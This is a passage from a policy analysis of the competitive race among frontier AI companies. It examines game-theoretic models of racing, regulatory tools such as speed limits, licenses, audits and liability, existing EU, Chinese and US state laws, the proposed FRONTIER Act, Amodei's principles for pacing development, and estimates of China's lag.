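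The White House Accord leaves each company free to choose its speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Its audits might still lower the risk by making safety research more productive. In that case, companies race somewhat faster because speed has become less dangerous, which offsets 26% to 34% of the improvement.

### More companies, more racing

Adding a company strengthens both reasons to hurry, because each company has one more rival to take the prize from and bears a smaller part of the total danger. In Gan's scenario, two racing companies put 11% of their compute into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. These figures assume that adding a company doesn't by itself add danger. If it does, each company may do less research as the field grows, but the total risk still rises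 in the cases Gan calculated, of up to five companies.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so, as Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

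The critical number also matters for limits on chips. More resources per company always shorten the race. They can lower the risk when there are few companies, because each has enough for both speed and safety, but they raise it when there are many. A government that rations compute without considering how many companies are racing could therefore increase the risk.

Mergers would reduce the number of racers, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. But mergers seem to be a poor substitute for a common rule. In Gan's figures, the chance of catastrophe is still 53% with two racing companies, compared with 6% for three companies under a common rule.

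### When a rule only slows useful work

Slowing down has drawbacks, and in some races the companies are right to hurry. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that can skip safety work to move faster, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out their winnings. In the model, companies tend to copy whichever behavior has been more successful.

In a short race, the final prize is much larger than any income along the way. If the prize is worth 1 and two safe companies finish in one unit of time, they average 0.5 each per unit of time. Two unsafe companies that move 1.5 times as fast average 0.75(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the chance of a disaster that costs them their winnings. When *p* is above one third, that is less than 0.5, so the companies do better if both are safe.

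They may not end up safe, however. An unsafe company racing a safe one gets to the whole prize first and averages 1.5(1 − *p*), while the safe one gets nothing. Against one rival of each kind, a safe company collects 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in total, and an unsafe one collects (1.5 + 0.75)(1 − *p*) = 2.25(1 − *p*). Safe behavior earns more only if *p* is above about 0.78.

A rule therefore helps when the chance of disaster is between 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the danger alone deters companies, and below 0.33, a rule only slows useful work. With more companies in the race, the range in which a rule helps grows, and the range in which danger alone is enough disappears.

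In a long race, where companies depend mainly on the income they earn along the way, they are more careful at some levels of risk than is good for them as a group. Strict monitoring then discourages risks worth taking.

This is a good argument against applying a speed limit to every AI product, but a weak one against limiting the most dangerous work. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the racers' average winnings, so a 30% chance of a disaster that also killed bystanders would still fall in what they call the "innovation zone". If we count harm to the public, a rule is worth having at much lower levels of risk.

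### What each kind of rule changes

| Kind of rule | Effect on the contest | Effect on the unshared danger | What the government must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | No company can legally pull ahead by exceeding it | Every company adds less danger | How companies use compute, or how risky their work is |
| License | Delays the prize, but companies still race to qualify | Keeps out models that fail the test | Whether a model is safe enough |
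| Audit | Little by itself | Little, unless it improves safety work | Whether companies do what they say |
| Liability | Leaves the prize alone | Makes a company pay for harm to others | Who caused the harm, and its cost |

Speed limits come closest to Gan's common rule. The AI Futures Project suggests four kinds. A government could order a temporary pause in improving frontier models. It could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research. It could let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Or it could cap the risk each company runs, as estimated by outside assessors, at perhaps 1% a month.

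The choice among these depends on whether a government would rather risk more danger than it intended or a longer delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that limits on compute shares fix when new capabilities arrive but let the risk vary with how well safety research works, whereas a cap on risk fixes the risk and lets the arrival date vary. A cap that causes a year's delay under Gan's main assumptions would cause 25 months' delay if safety research were half as productive, and 52 months' if it were a quarter as productive. Inspectors can also measure compute more easily than the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

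Even compute has to be sorted into categories, and companies could label capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes making them publish their safety research. A company that disguised capability research this way would pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors. In Gan's model of the race, companies that immediately published all their capability findings would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none could get ahead. The model doesn't account for the fact that foreign competitors could also read the findings.

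Licensing requires companies to get permission in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes pre-approvals and "release gate regulation" tied to the amount of compute. A license that covers only release leaves companies free to race internally by using an unreleased model to build the next one. To slow the race, a license would also have to cover training or internal use.

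An audit produces findings that somebody else has to act on. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, would evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore work only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. Audits matter more as support for other rules, because they raise the chance of catching a company that breaks those rules.

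Liability addresses the danger that companies leave others to bear. In Gan's scenario, it could at best reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 33%, the figure in the earlier table's row where only the contest remains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows how large the liability would have to be. In its model, two companies decide when to deploy a powerful AI, and a failure ruins both, whichever one deployed it. The loss from ruin therefore doesn't affect a company's choice between going first and going second.

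Suppose deployment costs $1 billion and works safely 80% of the time, and a failure costs each company $10 billion. If the winner takes everything, a racing company deploys once the prize is worth $1.25 billion. Given the losses to both companies, it should wait until the prize is worth $6.25 billion. A liability of $20 billion for a failure, twice one company's loss, would make it wait that long.

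No company could pay that much for a catastrophe that threatened everyone, and there might be nobody left to collect. Tan therefore suggests that companies deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. This amounts to a license with a deposit. Tan concedes that a company expecting total dominance might accept the loss, so he also proposes sharing the prize, which reduces the incentive to race. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would have the same effect as the $20 billion liability.

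### Fines and orders to stop

As in the two-company game, a company complies if the chance of detection times the penalty is larger than its gain from a breach. If it would gain $500 million from a breach and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $1 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.5). If the chance is only 10%, the penalty must exceed $5 billion.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a version of this condition to India's data protection law. In its example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while being breached and caught costs it 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. Compliance is therefore cheaper if the yearly chance of being breached and caught is above about 3%. Because the penalty is so much larger than the cost of complying, the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

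In an AI race, the fine may also be too small. In Gan's scenario, a year's lead raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. If the prize were worth $100 billion, the lead would be worth about $22 billion, and with a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $44 billion to deter the company. In Han and colleagues' short race, an unsafe company that gets caught loses only its income from that step, so detection makes almost no difference to a company racing for the final prize.

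A company that pays a fine keeps its lead, but an order to halt a training run or withhold a model until rivals catch up can take that lead away. If the company in the first example loses its $500 million gain whenever inspectors catch it, the additional penalty need only exceed $500 million instead of $1 billion. With a 90% chance of detection, about $56 million is enough. Some penalty is still necessary, because a company that only had to give back its gains when caught would lose nothing by trying.

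An order also spares the government from working out what a breach is worth. A company will pay a fine if it expects to gain more from the breach. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that knows less than a company about the company's technology and motives. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on speed that moves as the regulator learns more, with no charge below it and an infinite charge above it. A company that goes slower than the cap may have learned something worrying, so the regulator has no reason to push it to speed up. The model has only one company and assumes that the cap holds. A court order comes closer to such a cap than a fixed fine does, if the court can keep raising the penalty until the company obeys.

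Orders still depend on detecting breaches, and the time available to do so can shrink. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause between two countries, but the reasoning about compute applies to companies too. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so anyone who secretly resumes research later can move faster than they could have at the start. In Gan's example, a competitor six months behind the paused leader needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes at the start of the pause, but less than six if it resumes two years in. Inspectors have only that long to discover the breach before the competitor catches up.

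## Do existing laws give governments enough power over AI companies?

By December 2026, the European Union, China, California, New York and Illinois had all adopted binding rules for companies that build advanced AI, but the United States had no comparable federal law. To stop a race, officials need a rule against racing, a way to find out who broke it, and penalties that exceed the gain from breaking it. None of these jurisdictions has a rule against racing, so a company can obey every rule in the table below and still develop its models as fast as it likes.

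| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Largest penalty | Can it delay or stop a model? | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the EU market | Power to fine began August 2, 2026; no known fine |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No | In force since January 1, 2026; no known penalty |
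| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No | Starts January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| China's generative AI measures | Pass a security assessment and register before public launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | Depends on the law broken; up to 5% of turnover for grave misuse of personal data | Yes | Yes, mainly over content and unregistered services |

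### Europe and China can hold back a model

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began in August 2025. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

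Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and test a model, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the company to fix the problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its turnover. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. The power to withdraw a model therefore does little about one that a company keeps for its own use, perhaps to build its next model.

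China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before it opens a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this includes most chatbots, and the requirement works much like a license. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, after regulators had cleared it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, the agency acted against more than 3,500 products.

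China's government can already hold back a model, but the purpose of this power is mostly to control content. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", and requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a Chinese company can use an unregistered model internally for as long as it wants.

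### Three American states require disclosure

The three state laws follow one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their heaviest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

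Companies also have to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists deadlines of 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and 24 hours in all three if people are in imminent danger. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an outsider with no financial interest in the company.

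The three states with these laws make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to lawmakers' estimates reported by Dougherty (2026). A company that sells a model nationwide will probably follow one set of procedures everywhere, so the laws are likely to affect what it does in other states too. But they don't give any state official the power to block a model.

However, the laws can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If a company promises in its framework to hold back a model that fails a test and then releases it anyway, the attorney general can sue. But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. In Illinois, a company can drop a promise that has become expensive, though it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

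### Fines that a company could afford

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could earn an extra $500 million in profit by releasing a model three months early. California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is less than an hour of the company's revenue, and the $3 million maximum in New York and Illinois is less than three hours. The maximum EU fine would be $300 million, or 11 days of revenue, so the company would still come out $200 million ahead even if the Commission were certain to catch it.

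The gain may be far larger than $500 million if an early model also helps a company win the race. In Gan's scenario with three evenly matched companies, a three-month lead raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to about 38.5%. With a prize of $100 billion, that increase is worth about $5 billion. Three months is also enough to change the companies' order in the race. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

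EU fines grow with revenue, so some AI companies risk much larger fines than others. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and 3% of that is more than $10 billion. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, Google could be fined 35 times as much as a company with $10 billion in revenue, although both might be competing for the same prize. The Commission also tends to fine companies far less than the law allows. In April 2025, it fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, which was less than 0.2% of Apple's turnover, while the Act allows up to 10%.

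The state laws can still deter companies even though the fines are small. If an attorney general proved in court that a company had broken its own published safety promises, the company could lose customers, recruits and investors. But this threat works best against companies that market themselves as careful, and those are probably not the ones that most need deterring.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious federal proposal before Congress in 2026 came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their first draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, appeared in June, days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call (2026) reported. They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23.

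The bill puts companies in three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It has to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years. It has to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
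- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It also has to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", or verifier, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, for which the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. Verifiers would have a harder job, because they would have to report at least every six months, cover models that the company uses only internally, and decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing benefits against risk in this way could permit a good deal of danger, because a company that expects its model to cure several diseases can defend a large risk by pointing to a larger benefit.

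A company that breaks the audit or verification rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, or about $90 million for one violation that lasts three months. This is much more than any state can impose, but the company in the example would still gain by breaking the rules and paying the penalty.

The strongest part of the bill is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 more, so a company could lose 135 days before the Secretary had to renew the order. The fine for defying it would be up to $10 million per violation per day, or $1.35 billion for one violation lasting all 135 days. Anyone who willfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years, a penalty the company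 couldn't take on for them.

No American official clearly has this kind of power by statute today, and the bill would apply it to internal models, which the EU's power to withdraw doesn't cover. But unlike a common rule, an emergency order stops one company because of findings about its models, while its rivals can keep going. In the two-company game, this resembles fining A while B races. It may prevent a disaster at A without giving B any reason to slow down.

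The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but if the procedure proved too slow or narrow, a president could not legally use another one on the same grounds.

Much of the system would take time to set up. If Congress passed the bill at the end of January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late July to write rules for licensing verifiers. Companies would have a year after the first license was issued to hire a verifier, so verification might not be compulsory until the second half of 2028. The emergency power could take effect before those rules were written.

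It is doubtful that any of this will happen. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and that there had been no further action as of early September. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### What preemption would take away

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. It can set a minimum and let states demand more, or it can forbid them to go further. The FRONTIER Act would mostly do the latter. It would bar states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws to be preempted. The June draft would have preempted state laws for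 three years, but the FRONTIER Act sets no end date.

Supporters want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* promises "a uniform national standard" instead. This is a sensible aim, and a rule that binds every American competitor has to be national in effect. But the three state laws so far are nearly the same, and as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, each lets a company comply by meeting a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent. Congress could therefore get most of the uniformity without forbidding states to do more.

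A speed limit on AI development is not among the subjects on which the bill would preempt state law, so California could perhaps still pass one. But the state could not require the reports and audits that would show whether companies were obeying the limit, or make companies get a certificate before they trained a model, so the limit would be very hard to enforce.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue companies for breaking the federal audit rules. Only the Secretary of Commerce could order a model stopped, so no state could do it if a Secretary didn't want to.

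### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) named five principles for legislation on frontier AI companies. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but he thinks that during the most dangerous stretch of AI's development, AI companies need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The table draws on the fuller account in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

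| Principle | What the law would require | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | No |
| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed testers examine each model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use | Only if a model is too dangerous |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly an employee's access check the company's safety practices | No |
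| A limit on self-improvement | A much stronger model can't help build the next one until a waiting period ends | Yes |
| Pacing the frontier | The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Yes |

The first three principles resemble the FRONTIER Act, although Amodei would let the government block training without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent. The last two have no counterpart in the bill or the state laws.

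The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days for its own models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

A wait of 90 days would delay research by less than 90 days, because researchers could go on using the older model. Suppose the new model would let them work twice as fast. During the wait, they do 90 days of work at the old speed, which would have taken 45 days with the new model, so they lose 45 days. If the new model made them ten times as fast, they would lose 81 days. For a wait of *W* days and a new model that makes research *s* times as fast, the loss is

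*W* × (1 − 1/*s*).

The rule therefore slows companies most when self-improvement is fastest, which is a strong point in its favor. If speed doubles, Anthropic's 14 days set it back only a week.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this contemptible. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once self-improvement takes off, AI needs six more generations to reach the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would delay this by at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, a more serious slowdown but still not the stop he wants.

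A waiting period would also need careful drafting. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might train a series of slightly stronger models and argue that none was a significant advance. Inspectors would have to know how staff used a model inside the company, because Anthropic's version forbids using it for capability research but not for safety research. A regulator would have to deal with these problems, but they don't justify abandoning the rule.

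Amodei had earlier considered pacing frontier AI development by limiting the compute that companies use for capability research. According to the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he now prefers capability thresholds, under which an agency would block a model that became more capable without matching safety and security. Companies would then have a reason to make models safer, not just to train them more slowly. But thresholds would demand more from the regulator, because judging whether a model's safeguards match its abilities is harder than counting compute.

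Parekh says the combination of testing and thresholds is close to a license to train, and calls it the essay's most far-reaching idea. He also contrasts it with an essay that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published the same day. They too called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but they proposed no waiting period and no government role in enforcement.

### What regulators can see

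Under the American state laws, officials mostly see what companies send them. In Illinois, large companies will submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is good at responding to floods but has little experience with AI training. California's incident reports also go to its emergency services office. New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which does know how to supervise companies with more money and staff than it has.

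The European Commission's AI Office has more specialists, with over 125 staff in 2025, although many of them worked on promoting AI or on other parts of the Act. The main difficulty may be expertise rather than numbers, since 20 inspectors at each of about five frontier companies would be only 100 people. They would have to understand frontier research well enough to spot capability work labeled as safety work, and the companies recruit from the same small group of experts at salaries that governments can't match.

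Hiring private auditors doesn't remove this shortage. Latham & Watkins warns companies that traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the financial independence that Illinois requires. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers much better access, including to unredacted records, staff and systems on request. It would also shield them from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. That might persuade more organizations to do the job, but it would give them less reason to do it well, though the threat of losing their license would partly offset this.

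Evaluators embedded in AI companies could see the most. The nonprofit METR began assessing Anthropic after the company agreed to an outside assessment in October 2026. According to The Straits Times, METR published its finding in November that AI's help had nearly doubled the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving. A speed limit would have to control this rate, but none of the three state laws requires a company to report it.

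Amodei's model for these evaluators is bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. The law gives bank examiners their access, and a bank can't remove them. METR, however, is at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed, and another company could refuse or keep METR away from the relevant projects. A statute could fix this by giving evaluators a right to stay and requiring them to report to an agency that can act on what they find.

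### Whether existing powers would be enough if governments used them

Governments have sometimes used laws that were not about AI to restrain AI companies. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks while it changed its privacy practices. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal government still had the power to require these reports, but the new president didn't want them.

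Defenders of existing law can add that the Commission has barely begun to use its powers, and that courts can make companies pay for harm without a new regulator. The FRONTIER Act's ban on other federal routes also suggests that its drafters thought a president might use them. On this view, officials should try the powers they have before legislators create new ones.

The examples show that governments can quickly block a product or demand information, but not that they could slow a race. Italy blocked ChatGPT without slowing OpenAI's research, and Biden's order required companies to report large training runs but didn't limit them. If officials stretched an old law to restrict training, the company would sue, and a court might well take longer to decide than the few months that separate the leading companies. None of these powers clearly lets an official set one pace for every frontier company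 in the country. Without such a power, a company that slows down still has to worry about the others, and Amodei warns that a single defector could endanger the public.

Existing powers therefore seem insufficient to control the pace of AI development, though sufficient to deal with some dangerous models. The EU could probably force a recklessly released model off its market, and China certainly could. The United States has disclosure rules in a few states but no clear power to stop a training run.

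Congress could create that power, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. But a bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passed. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto is a chance for light-touch rules. Any federal law passed in the next two years is therefore more likely to require audits and reports than to limit the speed of AI development.

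## What happens when a competitor is in another country?

Suppose the United States enacted a speed limit on AI development, and a competent agency enforced it on every frontier company in the country. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, could still go as fast as it liked.

Theories of AI regulation often leave out foreign competitors. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that compete to oversee AI companies and slow down any company they catch being unsafe. For simplicity, it assumes one government with enough power to make every company work with a regulator. Amodei's September essay addressed foreign companies, but put them last. According to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), he wanted evaluators inside AI companies, then common limits among companies in democracies, and then talks with authoritarian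 governments "to the extent this is possible". Until those talks succeed, the limits would cover only companies in democracies.

### A fine on one company

In this version of the two-company game, the government fines company A 2 points for racing but can't fine company B, which is abroad.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets 1 |

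The fine makes A careful but leaves B racing, so A gets 0 and B gets 4. With no rule, each would have gotten 1.

This is bad for A, and for a government that cares only about how A does. But the payoffs don't include the danger to the public, and one company is now racing instead of two. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from whichever company is more capable, so slowing A makes everyone safer only if A is ahead, and only until B catches up.

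A fine on A can sometimes stop B from racing, even if nobody fines B. If a lone racer gets 2 points instead of 4, as in the Stag Hunt, B races only because it fears that A will. Once the fine makes A careful, B gets 3 points by being careful and 2 by racing, so it is careful too. A law also gives B better evidence that A will be careful than a promise would, because B can read the law and watch the courts enforce it.

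So a government needs to reach a foreign competitor only if that competitor would race even with nothing to fear. Moonshot probably would, because it could win customers from American companies that had slowed down.

### How far ahead American companies are

If American companies have a long enough lead, a rule can slow them without letting anyone overtake them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lead by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored that high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that.

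CAISI, the US government's testing center, uses a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from the study of exams. It estimates how hard tasks are and how capable models are from which models solve which tasks. On the scale that CAISI (2026) used for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. A model with a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) would have a 75% chance (3 to 1) with 200 more points, and a 90% chance (9 to 1) with 400 more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

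Others measure particular abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both test skill at cyberattacks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need.

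| Source | Models behind the frontier | What the tests measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General capability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
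| Barry, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 3 months |

Estimates of China's lag differ partly because they were made at different times. CAISI tested DeepSeek's model in April, before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, American AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Epoch AI's estimate, which put the gap at three months in October 2025, fluctuates less because it is an average over several months.

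The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Companies can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so a follower may look closer to the frontier than it is. As models improve, old tests also become too easy and stop distinguishing good models from better ones, so SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scores models against the best result from the same period.

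These figures only approximate the American lead over China. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, and a Chinese company may keep its best model closed. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, so China led by about three months among open-weight models. Companies on both sides may also have better models that they haven't released. An American lead of three months is the most recent figure and the most cautious one for a government considering slowing its own companies, though the real lead may well be longer.

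### Spending the lead

A country's lead shrinks when it slows its own companies down and foreign ones keep going. A rule that delays each model generation by 3 months erases a 6-month lead after two generations, and a 2-month delay erases it after three.

Some of the delay may pass on to the follower, because a company that copies the leader has to wait for something to copy. If the lead is *L* months, the rule costs *d* months per generation, and a share *s* of each delay passes on, the lead lasts for

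*L* / (*d* × (1 − *s*))

generations. If half of each delay passes on, the lead lasts twice as long. The table gives the number of generations for the current range of estimates and, for comparison, for the six-month lead.

| Lead | Rule costs 3 months, none passes on | Rule costs 2 months, none passes on | Rule costs 3 months, half passes on | Rule costs 2 months, half passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
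| 3 months | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 6 months | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 months | 2.7 | 4 | 5.3 | 8 |

If each new model doubled the speed of research, Amodei's 90-day wait would shorten a lead by 45 days per generation, so a 93-day lead would last about two generations. With Anthropic's own 14-day wait, the same lead would last 13 generations.

In Gan's scenario, a common rule lengthened the most dangerous period of AI development from 18 months to 69. If foreign competitors did not slow down at all, a three-month lead would cover only 6% of the extra 51 months. The regulated companies could take all 51 months without falling behind only if those competitors were also delayed by 48 months, or 94% as long.

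Milder rules would barely shorten the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with an American advantage of about ten to one in compute. A rule that slowed progress by 2% would add less than four days to a six-month generation, so a 93-day lead would last about 25 generations. Foreign competition is therefore a weak argument against audits and incident reports, though a much stronger one against a strict speed limit.

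### How much of a delay passes on

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that governments should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide the capability of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, espionage, and distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. A delay in American progress passes on through the derived part but not through the homegrown one.

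There is good evidence that the derived part is large. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) think o1 helped OpenAI's competitors simply by showing that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract answers from its models in more than 16 million exchanges. It concludes that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. If so, a leader that slows down should also slow its rivals somewhat.

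Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Doubling compute doesn't double the speed of research, so Parrack thinks the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. A Chinese company that relied on its own work would then progress at about 53% of the American company's speed (1 ÷ 1.9).

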